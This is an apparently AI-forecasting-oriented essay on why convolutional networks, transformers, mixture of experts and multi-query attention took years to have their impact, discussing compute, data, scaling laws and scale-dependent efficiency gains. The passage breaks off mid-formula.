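The arithmetic strongly supports Hooker's argument for 1989. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates that training AlexNet took about 6.5×10^17 FLOP. Counted the same way, LeCun's 1989 network took about 6×10^10 FLOP, ten million times less. Training AlexNet at the speed of that workstation would have taken some 80,000 years.

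The case is weaker for 2012. Dive into Deep Learning gives peak speeds of 1.6 trillion operations per second for each GPU and 0.2 trillion for a contemporary four-core processor, so the two GPUs together were about 16 times faster, rather than the hundreds of times that Understanding AI reports. On that estimate, training on the ordinary processor would have taken about three months instead of six days, which is slow but possible. The bigger problem would have been fitting in enough experiments. Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting the network and retraining it, according to Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, and a year has room for only four three-month runs, compared with about sixty six-day runs.

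Researchers with enough money could partly make up for a lack of GPUs by using many ordinary processors. Hooker mentions a Google network from 2012 that learned to recognise cats on 16,000 processor cores, and a team that solved the same task a year later with four GPUs and two cores. If processors doubled in speed every two years, then by 2008 a single one could have trained AlexNet in about a year. So by the time ImageNet came out, chips probably still made training much harder, but no longer made it impossible. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

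The available hardware may still influence which methods succeed. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the possibility that chips designed around transformers lead researchers to neglect alternatives, such as diffusion models for text, that might be better in the long run. A forecaster who accepts this should watch for new kinds of chip as well as new papers, because a new chip could revive a method that researchers have dismissed.

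### Data

In an epilogue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues call ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". Most earlier collections of labelled images had only tens of thousands of pictures, few enough for a network with 60 million weights to memorise. AlexNet risked memorising even the 1.2 million images it was trained on.

Researchers had evidence for the value of data long before this. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) trained a digit-reading network called LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 examples, and concluded that still more would help. When they added 540,000 distorted copies of the images, the error fell from 0.95% to 0.8%.

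But a large collection of photographs would have been very expensive to label at that time. When Li began in 2007, she and a student calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the photographs. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small tasks online, cut this to two years. Mechanical Turk was only a couple of years old, and the pictures came from the web. Li also had to ignore a mentor who told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

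Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024), in *How Small is Big Enough?*, make a case for the importance of CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset than ImageNet that Hinton's group released in 2009. It was small enough for a personal computer, so researchers could test designs on it before moving to ImageNet. Souza and colleagues interviewed and surveyed researchers and analysed citations to 28,393 papers. This is good evidence that CIFAR-10 was influential, but a dataset can be popular and appear in highly cited papers without having been the bottleneck. They themselves treat computing power as the earlier obstacle.

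An Epoch AI analysis of about a hundred vision models attributes roughly 45% of progress on ImageNet to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and only 10% to more data. That doesn't contradict Krizhevsky and colleagues, because the analysis measures progress on ImageNet and so can't measure what creating ImageNet was worth. (The argument has returned with language models, where some now credit better data with most of the recent progress in pretraining.)

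### Supporting methods

AlexNet also used techniques that LeCun did not have in 1989. The most important was a simpler function inside each unit, the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a test on CIFAR-10, a small network with these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with the traditional function. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without these units. If the sixfold gain also held for AlexNet, training it with the traditional function on an ordinary processor would have taken about a year and a half instead of six days.

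Another technique, dropout, switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step, so that units can't rely too much on each other. Without it, the network overfitted substantially. Training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images also reduced overfitting. Adding a second GPU to hold a larger network reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, balancing the activity of neighbouring units reduced it by 1.2, and using overlapping regions when summarising a layer reduced it by 0.3. Together, these last three changes explain at most about a quarter of the lead over the runner-up.

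All of these techniques could have been invented without a large computer. Andrej Karpathy improved the 1989 network by adding later techniques, which suggests that they would have been somewhat useful from the start. But rectified units and dropout reached their familiar form only in 2010 and 2012, when people were training networks large enough to need them badly.

Some systems from around that time had part of the combination, which makes a rough natural experiment possible:

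| System | Convolutional network | GPUs | Over a million labelled images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (1998) | Yes | No | No | Read cheques for banks |
| University of Amsterdam (2011) | No | Yes | Yes | Won ImageNet's object-location contest with 42.5% error |
| DanNet (2011) | Yes | Yes | No | Won four contests on smaller datasets |
| AlexNet (2012) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Won the object-location contest with 34.2% error and the classification contest with 15.3% |

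Researchers who had data and GPUs but did not use convolutional networks produced no breakthrough. Convolutional networks trained on GPUs also did not persuade the field without ImageNet. The table has no convolutional network trained on ImageNet with ordinary processors, which would best test Hooker's argument. On this evidence, data was the last obstacle removed, but if Li had released ImageNet in 1995, chips would still have held the method back for a decade or more.

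### Were convolutional networks asleep?

Banks were using convolutional networks by the mid-1990s. LeCun and colleagues describe a cheque reader built around LeNet-5. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, misread 1% and passed the rest to a human. The previous system read 68% correctly and also misread 1%. Banks considered such a machine worth buying once it could read half of all cheques with less than 1% error.

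Their system was a successful product even by the lowest reported figure for its use. Their abstract says that it read several million cheques a day, but their introduction says millions a month, as does an earlier paper by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*. The two figures differ by a factor of about thirty. Understanding AI quotes the journalist Cade Metz as writing that LeCun's technology at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States.

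The method had well-known inventors and paying business customers, so it was not ignored as Romans's supergravity paper was. But people overlooked the possibility that it could recognise almost anything in a photograph. When LeCun and others tried larger and more complex images, the results were poor, and by 2008 many researchers had moved to support vector machines, a rival method with more elegant mathematics. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

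The lag is about seven years if it ends with the cheque readers and 23 if it ends with AlexNet. The shorter figure is misleading for early warning, because an observer in 1998 could reasonably have thought that the method had already had its effect.

### Six breakthroughs and their datasets

Alexander Wissner-Gross's survey for Edge, whose averages of eighteen years for algorithms and under three for datasets came up earlier, includes convolutional networks as one of six cases:

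| Breakthrough | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion word-pieces from the web | 0 |
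| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Over fifty Atari games | 2 |

Wissner-Gross suggests that the algorithms for major breakthroughs often already exist in the literature and succeed once new datasets become available. But his list of breakthroughs, like any list of successes, leaves out old algorithms that failed even with a large new dataset.

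The end dates also mark when results got publicity. GoogLeNet got attention because it approached human performance, but AlexNet had come two years earlier and cheque-reading networks almost twenty years earlier. The choice of end date matters most for this row because GoogLeNet trained on essentially the same 1.2 million images as AlexNet. The error still fell from 16.4% to 6.7% in those two years, so the improvement must have come from better designs and more computation.

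Wissner-Gross also dates algorithms and datasets by different rules. The survey describes five of the six algorithms as a "variant of" an earlier one and counts an algorithm's age from its oldest recognisable ancestor, but it counts a dataset's age from its own release. Using the same rule for both mostly removes the difference in the case of GoogLeNet. Its architecture was new in 2014, so by the rule used for datasets the algorithm was zero years old. If ancestors count, ImageNet goes back at least to Caltech 101, a collection of 9,000 images that Li had assembled by 2004, so it was ten years old. The survey also leaves out chips, which tend to be recent at the time of any breakthrough for the same reason that datasets are.

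Soon after the Atari result, Wissner-Gross suggested in an essay that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long creative works and pass standardised exams within a few years, given the right data. Language models now do both, but they rely on the transformer, which did not exist yet, and on far more computation than anyone was using then. The prediction was right about the capability, but data was probably not all that was missing.

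### Who gave warning before 2012

Some people predicted early that neural networks would matter. Popular Science's *From the archives* recalls a 1989 article in which the journalist Naomi Freundlich attributed their resurgence to cheaper memory, more computing power and better learning methods. People give similar reasons for the 2012 breakthrough. But the revival she described faded in the 1990s, and a government that acted on her article would have been more than twenty years early.

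The advocates inside the field had a similar record. Hinton never stopped believing in neural networks, but Krizhevsky and colleagues admit that in the 1980s backpropagation "did not live up to the very high expectations of its advocates". The advocates were also unsure which version would work, so an outsider who trusted them completely could still have followed the wrong experiments. In the 2000s they put much of their effort into training networks on unlabelled data. AlexNet did without that step, although its designers still expected such training to help.

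Early published results did not clearly show that convolutional networks were better than other methods. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues compared their networks with many rivals on the same handwritten digits. The best combination of convolutional networks had an error of 0.7%, and the best support vector machine had 0.8%, with an uncertainty of about 0.1 percentage points. In 2012, on photographs, convolutional networks beat the best rival by eleven percentage points. They look like a scale-dependent innovation, and their advantage did not show on the small test. However, data grew along with compute, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

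A support vector machine with a 1.1% error needed about 14 million multiply-add operations to recognise a digit. An earlier convolutional network with the same error had only 260,000 connections, each needing about one such operation. A very attentive reader might have taken this as a clue that convolutional networks could grow much further than support vector machines. But this was only a difference in the computation needed to run the two methods, and it did not show that a larger convolutional network would learn to recognise objects such as leopards.

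Better evidence came in the last three years before the breakthrough. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a speech recogniser on Nvidia GPUs, and it worked surprisingly well. Hinton told a conference of a thousand researchers to buy the cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one. Nvidia refused, so even the company with most to gain did not foresee what was coming. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that a GPU-trained network set a record on handwritten digits in 2010, and that convolutional networks on GPUs achieved "superhuman" results in 2011, the year of DanNet's victories. By then an outsider could have seen that one method was winning contest after contest while support vector machines had barely improved on ImageNet, but could only have guessed that the method would also work on a thousand kinds of object.

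The year 2015, when the error fell below a human's, can stand in for the arrival of a dangerous capability, although recognising photographs is not itself dangerous in the sense used here. The total lag from 1989 is then 26 years. Someone who waited for proof would have had three years of warning, starting in October 2012. Someone willing to act on DanNet would have had four years, and someone willing to act on a single good result in speech would have had six, but acting on so little evidence would also have led to many false alarms.

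After 2012, further progress was easy to forecast. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in the AlexNet paper that all their experiments suggested the results would improve with faster GPUs and bigger datasets, and anyone could check this by entering the next contest. Some veteran vision researchers who heard Krizhevsky present the results in Florence remained unconvinced, but within months Google had bought the three inventors' company for $44 million.

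## The transformer: an efficiency gain that grows with computing power

Convolutional networks were invented more than twenty years before the fast chips and large dataset they needed were available. Both existed when researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017, and other researchers took up the idea within months. It still took three years to get to GPT-3 and almost five and a half to get to ChatGPT. During that time, researchers knew the transformer was better than earlier networks, but few people realised how much its advantage would grow with computing power.

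### How self-attention works

Before 2017, the best systems for text were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a running summary after each one. It can't process the fiftieth word until it has the summary from the forty-ninth, so fifty words take fifty steps in order, however many processors are available. This leaves much of a graphics chip's parallel capacity idle. Information from the first word also has to survive 49 updates.

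The transformer has no running summary. It connects every word directly to every other word through self-attention, which Vaswani and colleagues designed as follows:

1. Multiply the list of numbers that represents each word by three learned matrices. This gives the word a query, a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers.
2. Compare the word's query with the key of every word in the text by taking their dot product, a single number that is large if the two lists match.
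3. Divide these scores by √k, where k is the length of a key, and convert them into positive weights that add up to one. (The function that does this is called softmax.)
4. Average the values of all the words, using those weights. The result is the word's new representation.

In "The bank raised its rates", for example, a trained network might give "its" a query that matches the key of "bank", so the new representation of "its" would contain information about the bank. If the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, the whole calculation is

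Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √k) V

This calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a chip can do for all the words at once. During training, the network can predict every word of a passage at the same time, as long as the calculation hides later words from earlier positions. It still has to write new text one word at a time. Averaging ignores word order, so the network also adds a pattern of numbers that marks each position.

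Self-attention takes less computation than an LSTM for short texts but more for long ones. A self-attention layer takes roughly n²d operations for n words, where d is the length of each word's representation, while an LSTM layer takes roughly nd². In the basic 2017 model, d is 512, so self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations as an LSTM for a 50-word sentence but about ten times as many for a 5,000-word text.

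The translation results already showed a large gain in efficiency. In English-to-German translation, the basic transformer scored 27.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, after training with an estimated 3.3×10^18 FLOP. Google's previous system, an LSTM, scored 24.6 with seven times as much compute as the transformer. Several copies of the LSTM system combined scored 26.3 with 55 times as much compute as the transformer. A reader in 2017 could have calculated a compute-equivalent gain of at least seven, though only for one task and at one scale.

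### From a translation system to ChatGPT

The 2017 paper attracted attention quickly. By April 2018, *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) had used about four years of GPU time on experiments with the transformer, and its best model beat the winner of the previous year's contest in English-to-Czech translation. A month later, *Tensorized Self-Attention* (2018) proposed a modified transformer. Thousands of papers cited the 2017 paper before GPT-3 came out.

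OpenAI took the architecture from translation to predicting the next word of ordinary text, and then mainly made it bigger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives the training compute for GPT-3, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives it for Google's PaLM. The GPT-2 and GPT-4 figures are the Epoch AI estimates mentioned at the start.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
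|---|---|---|---|
| Larger 2017 transformer | June 2017 | 213 million | 2.3×10^19 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.9×10^21 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1×10^23 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 2.5×10^24 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Not published | 2.1×10^25 |

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. It was based on a successor to GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback to follow instructions, and anyone could use it through a web page. The last two and a half years of the lag between the transformer and ChatGPT therefore went partly into making a model useful to the public.

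### Three years instead of six

A forecaster in 2017 might have tried to predict the date of a model like GPT-3 from the growth of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues use a rate of 4.1× a year for notable models. The starting point is Barnett's estimate of 4×10^19 FLOP for all the experiments in the transformer paper:

growth needed = 3.14×10^23 / 4×10^19 ≈ 7,850

years = ln(7,850) / ln(4.1) ≈ 8.97 / 1.41 ≈ 6.4

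The forecast would have been late 2023, but GPT-3 arrived in May 2020, after less than three years. The compute behind the largest transformers had grown about twentyfold a year. (Starting from the largest single run of 2017 instead of the total makes the forecast slightly worse, at 6.7 years.)

Part of the error comes from the starting point, because the transformer experiments were small even for 2017. "Attention Is All You Need" compares its results with those of a rival group of translation models that took 1.2×10^21 FLOP to train, thirty times as much as all the transformer experiments together. Starting from that figure, the trend reaches GPT-3's training compute in about four years. A new method tested with little compute can be scaled up this much at once, because somebody is already using that much compute on an older method.

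The rest comes from treating the average growth rate across many developers as a limit, when any one of them can spend far more than the others. On the machine from the 2017 paper, training GPT-3 would have taken about 117 years at full speed. About 1,400 such machines, with some 11,000 chips in total, could in principle have done it in a month. That would have been very expensive, and the chips would have lost time exchanging data, but that type of chip already existed in 2017. The transformer's design also helped, because it can keep many chips busy at once.

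After the jump, growth was slower than the trend. PaLM came almost two years after GPT-3 and used eight times as much compute, while growth of 4.1× a year would have given about fifteen times. So the trend may work reasonably well over a decade and still be wrong by years about when a particular method will first run at large scale. A better way to estimate that date is to ask how much compute the most willing developer could put together. The largest runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could scale up a method demonstrated today with 4×10^19 FLOP by a factor of 2.5 million without using more compute than existing runs have used.

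### What people expected

Vaswani and colleagues were enthusiastic about the transformer but made modest predictions. They planned to apply it to images, audio and video, and to find ways of handling long inputs. They noted that bigger models did better, but they were comparing models with between 28 million and 213 million parameters, and they did not suggest building one a thousand times larger.

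Early follow-up work contained similar hints, though only about translation quality. *Training Tips* recommended the larger version of the model to anyone with a suitable GPU and at least a day to train it, and advised using as many GPUs at once as possible. *Tensorized Self-Attention* ran its comparisons on four GPUs for lack of resources, and cited reports that using four instead of eight lowered the score by more than one BLEU point. So in 2018, some researchers could not fully reproduce the transformer's advantage on their own hardware.

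Some people worried about language models before GPT-3. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, but released it that November. The warning was early, and the model turned out to be fairly harmless. A government that had acted on the warning might have been less willing to heed the next one.

Much better evidence came in January 2020 with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. They found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, falls smoothly and predictably as the model, its data and its training compute grow. Readers could therefore estimate the loss of a model far larger than any that existed. Kaplan and colleagues also compared transformers with LSTMs.

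But a forecast of a model's loss doesn't tell us what the model will be able to do. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a discussion among researchers after GPT-3 came out. They found it remarkable that GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples in its input merely because the model and its training data were larger. Several expected larger models to keep improving in this way. If experts were surprised in 2020, it would be unfair to expect an outsider to have foreseen this ability in 2017.

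January 2020 is a reasonable date for recognition. If ChatGPT stands in for the dangerous capability, the total lag was about five years and five months. Recognition took two years and seven months, which left two years and ten months of usable warning. If GPT-3 is the endpoint, the warning was only four months. If the endpoint is the offensive cyber skill of the best models in 2026, the warning was about six years, although those models also depend on later methods.

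### Two lines with different slopes

The transformer's advantage grows because its loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute increases. For a well-designed network of either kind, the loss L after training with compute C roughly follows a power law:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants for each architecture. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the loss above E falls in a straight line as compute grows, and α is the steepness of that line. Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM.

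Ten times more compute cuts the transformer's loss above E by about 19%, since 10^(−0.093) is 0.81, and the LSTM's by about 14%. The LSTM needs 24 times more compute to get the same 19% cut. The compute-equivalent gain therefore grows by a factor of 2.4 every time the transformer's compute grows tenfold.

The general formula comes from setting the two losses equal. If the transformer uses compute C_T and the LSTM needs C_L to match it, then

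A_T × C_T^(−0.093) = A_L × C_L^(−0.067)

C_L = b × C_T^(0.093 / 0.067) = b × C_T^1.39

CEG = C_L / C_T = b × C_T^0.39

where b is a constant that depends on A_T and A_L. If both lines had the same slope, the exponent in the last row would be zero and the gain would be b at every scale. On the graph, a scale-invariant innovation moves the line without tilting it, while the transformer tilts it as well.

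Speech recognition provides separate evidence that the transformer's efficiency gain grows with compute. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) found slopes of 0.197 for transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs. By the same calculation, the gain there grows by a factor of 1.5 for each tenfold increase in compute, a good deal weaker than the effect above.

### Measuring the gain

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain a much-cited estimate by Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to test results they had collected for 231 language models. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a rate that implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2014 to 2023. They never observed a gain that large, and they warned that it might not apply to small models. They credited the transformer with a gain of 7.2× (95% confidence interval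 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000× gain through experiments. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference, and the gains overlapped. Based on the separate tests, four post-2017 improvements should have given 3.55× together, but they gave 1.33×. Even when the researchers included generous estimates from other papers for what they had not tested, the total at small scale was about 76×, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

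They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text, adjusting the learning rate separately for each kind of network. The transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to about 20 million. They measured the gain at two levels of loss and extrapolated from there:

| Where they compare the two | Gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 3.4 above E | 7.9× | Experiments |
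| Loss of 2.5 above E | 29× | Experiments |
| Typical compute of notable models in 2017 | About 77× | Extrapolation |
| Typical compute in 2023 (1.3×10^22 FLOP) | 352× | Extrapolation |

The slopes explain the first two rows. Lowering the loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 27 times more compute with the transformer and about 98 times more with the LSTM, so the transformer's efficiency advantage grows by a factor of 3.6, from 7.9 times to about 29 times.

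The 352× gain applies if developers divided their compute between model size and data as Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020. Correcting that division multiplies the gain by 3.7. Newer components and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, multiply it by about another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360×. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues use logarithms to calculate each change's share of the total. The two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the better division of compute, together give about 1,309×, so their share is log(1,309) / log(3,360), or 88%.

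By this account, most algorithmic progress came from using two ideas at ever larger scale, though it looked like a steady stream of new ones. Developers with little compute would therefore have gained much less. At 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold improvement over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in hardware.

### A mistake that was hard to see at small scale

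The correction to the 2020 scaling laws is a second example of a gain that grows with compute, and it required no new architecture. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and word-pieces of training data as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate.

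DeepMind showed this with two models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 325 billion word-pieces, while Chinchilla had 70 billion and trained on 1.34 trillion. They used almost the same compute, about 5.5×10^23 FLOP, but Chinchilla performed better on most tests and was cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size.

The 2020 rule was wrong partly because its evidence came from small models. Later researchers also attributed the error to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and to their fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The error hardly mattered for models of the size they tested, but the waste grows with scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the 2020 rule takes about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3×10^22 and 11 times at the scale of GPT-3.

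OpenAI did not follow the rule exactly, however. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion word-pieces, while the rule called for about 510 billion parameters and only 100 billion word-pieces. By the same equations, a well-balanced model could have matched GPT-3 with about a third of its compute. This agrees with Ho and colleagues' estimate that the gain from the correction was two to four times for the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which rule most developers used.

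In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives two reasons why the correction took two years. It made little difference until training runs became huge, and finding it required many expensive runs. Once it was public, any developer could apply it to the next model with the chips they already had. For that kind of improvement, the delay between recognition and use is only the time it takes to start another training run.

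### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments used very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on about 40 word-pieces per parameter, using roughly 2×10^17 FLOP. The 2023 figures are for models with 65,000 times more compute, and extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the slope. When Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total of 3,360× changes to between 485× and 35,860×. An earlier abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930× for the same period. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress in all these versions, so that finding is more reliable than any of the totals.

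The comparison could also be biased in either direction. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, while the field spent years finding the best settings for transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 word-pieces, and Ho and colleagues point out that transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts, so the results could understate the gap. Some earlier studies of other architectures found hardly any difference in slope, which is a reason not to assume that every new architecture behaves like the transformer.

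In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, accepts that scale dependence probably explains much of it. But he objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude from small models, and thinks better data matters at least as much. He notes that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods can't easily explain. Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. Those figures include data and the later stages of training, so they don't measure the same thing as the experiments.

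Byrnes goes further than Gundlach and colleagues. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have added less than 10×, or about 30% a year. To illustrate the problem with the faster estimates, he imagines that the transformer was N times more efficient than the LSTM at 2018's scale and 10N times at 2025's, with nothing invented in between. A statistician who compared everything with the LSTM would still report a tenfold gain from better algorithms over those seven years.

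One reader of his post thought the data might be good enough to avoid this mistake, because they include models of different sizes from the same year, but conceded that compute and time rise together so closely that the results are very noisy. Another listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A member of their team replied that the paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023, the period of Ho's estimate, and that most of those techniques came later. The reply is fair, but it also means that the 88% is weak evidence about progress since mid-2023.

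The same reader pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of open models from 2023 on a test of common sense, using about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data included about twenty times more text from books. This is hard to settle with public information, because companies rarely release the data needed to train both designs on the same text.

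Byrnes makes a similar point about nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from more efficient use of the chips and 8× from better data. These are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. But they show how an observer could credit algorithms with a large gain that came mostly from other sources.

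### Could anyone have seen it in 2017?

Gundlach and colleagues warn that scale-dependent innovations may look modest in small experiments, so researchers might have to use a lot of compute before they can tell which ones will be transformative. Some could even make small models worse. A review by Josephson and colleagues similarly found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer only partly fits this pattern. Its inventors needed only one machine to show that it was better than an LSTM, but showing what it could do took thousands of times more compute.

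Measuring the slopes would have been much cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 GPUs, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. A university group could have run a similar comparison within months of the transformer paper and found that the gap widens with scale. Part of the recognition might then have come two years earlier. The group would have needed to know which two architectures to compare and how to tune them, which is much easier in hindsight. It would also have measured only loss, not what a model with low loss can do. Still, a forecaster who sees a promising new method can ask for results at several scales, and should worry more about a modest gain that grows with scale than about a larger one that stays the same.

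Larger budgets also make such methods easier to notice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. A badly built one would then be perhaps 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, rather than 1,000 times, but its inventors could still hardly miss the difference. They would recognize its value much sooner after the discovery than people did in 2017. But they would already have the chips to train a very large model with it, so outsiders might get less warning.

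## Mixture of experts and multi-query attention: methods that looked weak at small scale

Mixture of experts and multi-query attention, two other methods used in today's large language models, have a worse record in small tests than the transformer, and they make some small models perform worse. A developer who tested every idea on a small model and kept only the ones that helped might have discarded both.

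### How mixture of experts works

An ordinary ("dense") network uses all its parameters for every word-piece, so making it ten times larger makes it about ten times more expensive to run. Mixture of experts loosens this link. Each layer of a transformer contains self-attention followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each word-piece separately. Mixture of experts replaces that one feed-forward network with many, called experts, and adds a small router. For each word-piece, the layer works as follows:

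1. The router multiplies the word-piece's representation by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest.
3. It converts the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to one.
4. Only those k experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs using the weights.

In symbols, the output for an input x is

y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

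where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and Gᵢ(x) is its weight. Most of the weights are zero, so the network can skip those experts. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, describe a test model with 384 such experts in a layer, of which 12 run for any word-piece, plus one that always runs. The model has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion at a time. This saves computation but not memory, since all 17.5 billion still have to be stored on some chip.

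### From 1991 to DeepSeek-V3

Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced mixtures of experts in 1991. Their mixture was the entire model, and early routers gave every expert some weight, so these mixtures saved no computation. In 2013, David Eigen and colleagues used mixtures as layers inside a deeper network and suggested that running only some of the experts could reduce computation.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made this work five months before the transformer paper, using LSTMs. They thought earlier attempts had failed partly because the datasets were too small, with at most 600,000 images. They also had to solve three engineering problems:

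- Graphics chips are efficient only when they process many examples together. If 1,024 word-pieces go to four experts each and there are 256 experts, an expert receives only 16 on average. Combining the word-pieces from 16 machines raises this to 256.
- The router tended to favour a few experts, which then got more training and so became even more attractive. A penalty for unequal use, known as load balancing, prevented this.
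- The experts are on different chips, so data has to travel to them and back. A chip may calculate thousands of times faster than it can exchange data, so the team made each expert large enough to do thousands of operations for every number it received.

The results were impressive even with little compute. One model with 4.3 billion parameters slightly beat the best published LSTM after the same number of passes through the data, using 6% as much computation per word. It trained in 15 hours on 16 chips. The reported speeds imply about 6×10^17 FLOP for that run and 8×10^18 for the team's best model on the same benchmark, a fifth of the total for the transformer paper. Shazeer and colleagues already aimed to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, and expected that adding hardware would be enough to do it.

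Later work mainly made the method practical at that size. Google's GShard (2020) automated spreading a transformer's experts over many chips. Google's Switch Transformer (2021) sent each word-piece to only one expert and trained about seven times faster than a dense model that used the same computation per word-piece. In early 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek divided the experts into smaller ones and added shared experts that always run. DeepSeek-V3, released that December with 671 billion parameters, balanced the load largely by adjusting each expert's score up or down after every training step. This allowed a weaker penalty for uneven load, which interferes less with learning.

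DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) derive a gain of about 11× from this comparison, but acknowledge that the two models differ in many other ways.

*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) calls mixture of experts standard in large language models. The engineering is still difficult, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes software built to deal with it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders can't say exactly how widespread the method is.

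DeepSeek-V3 came 33 years after the Jacobs paper and almost eight years after the 2017 paper. Good evidence for mixture of experts was public throughout those eight years, so much of that time could have served as warning.

### How multi-query attention works

Each layer of a transformer runs self-attention several times in parallel, and each of these "heads" has its own queries, keys and values. The model writes text one word-piece at a time and compares each new piece with all the earlier ones, so the chip stores the keys and values of the earlier pieces and rereads them at every step. Chips can calculate up to a hundred times faster than they can read from memory, so they spend most of this time waiting for data.

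Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, proposed that the heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values. With h heads, the stored data becomes h times smaller. Leaving out constant factors, the number of memory accesses per arithmetic operation is

ordinary attention: n/d + 1/b

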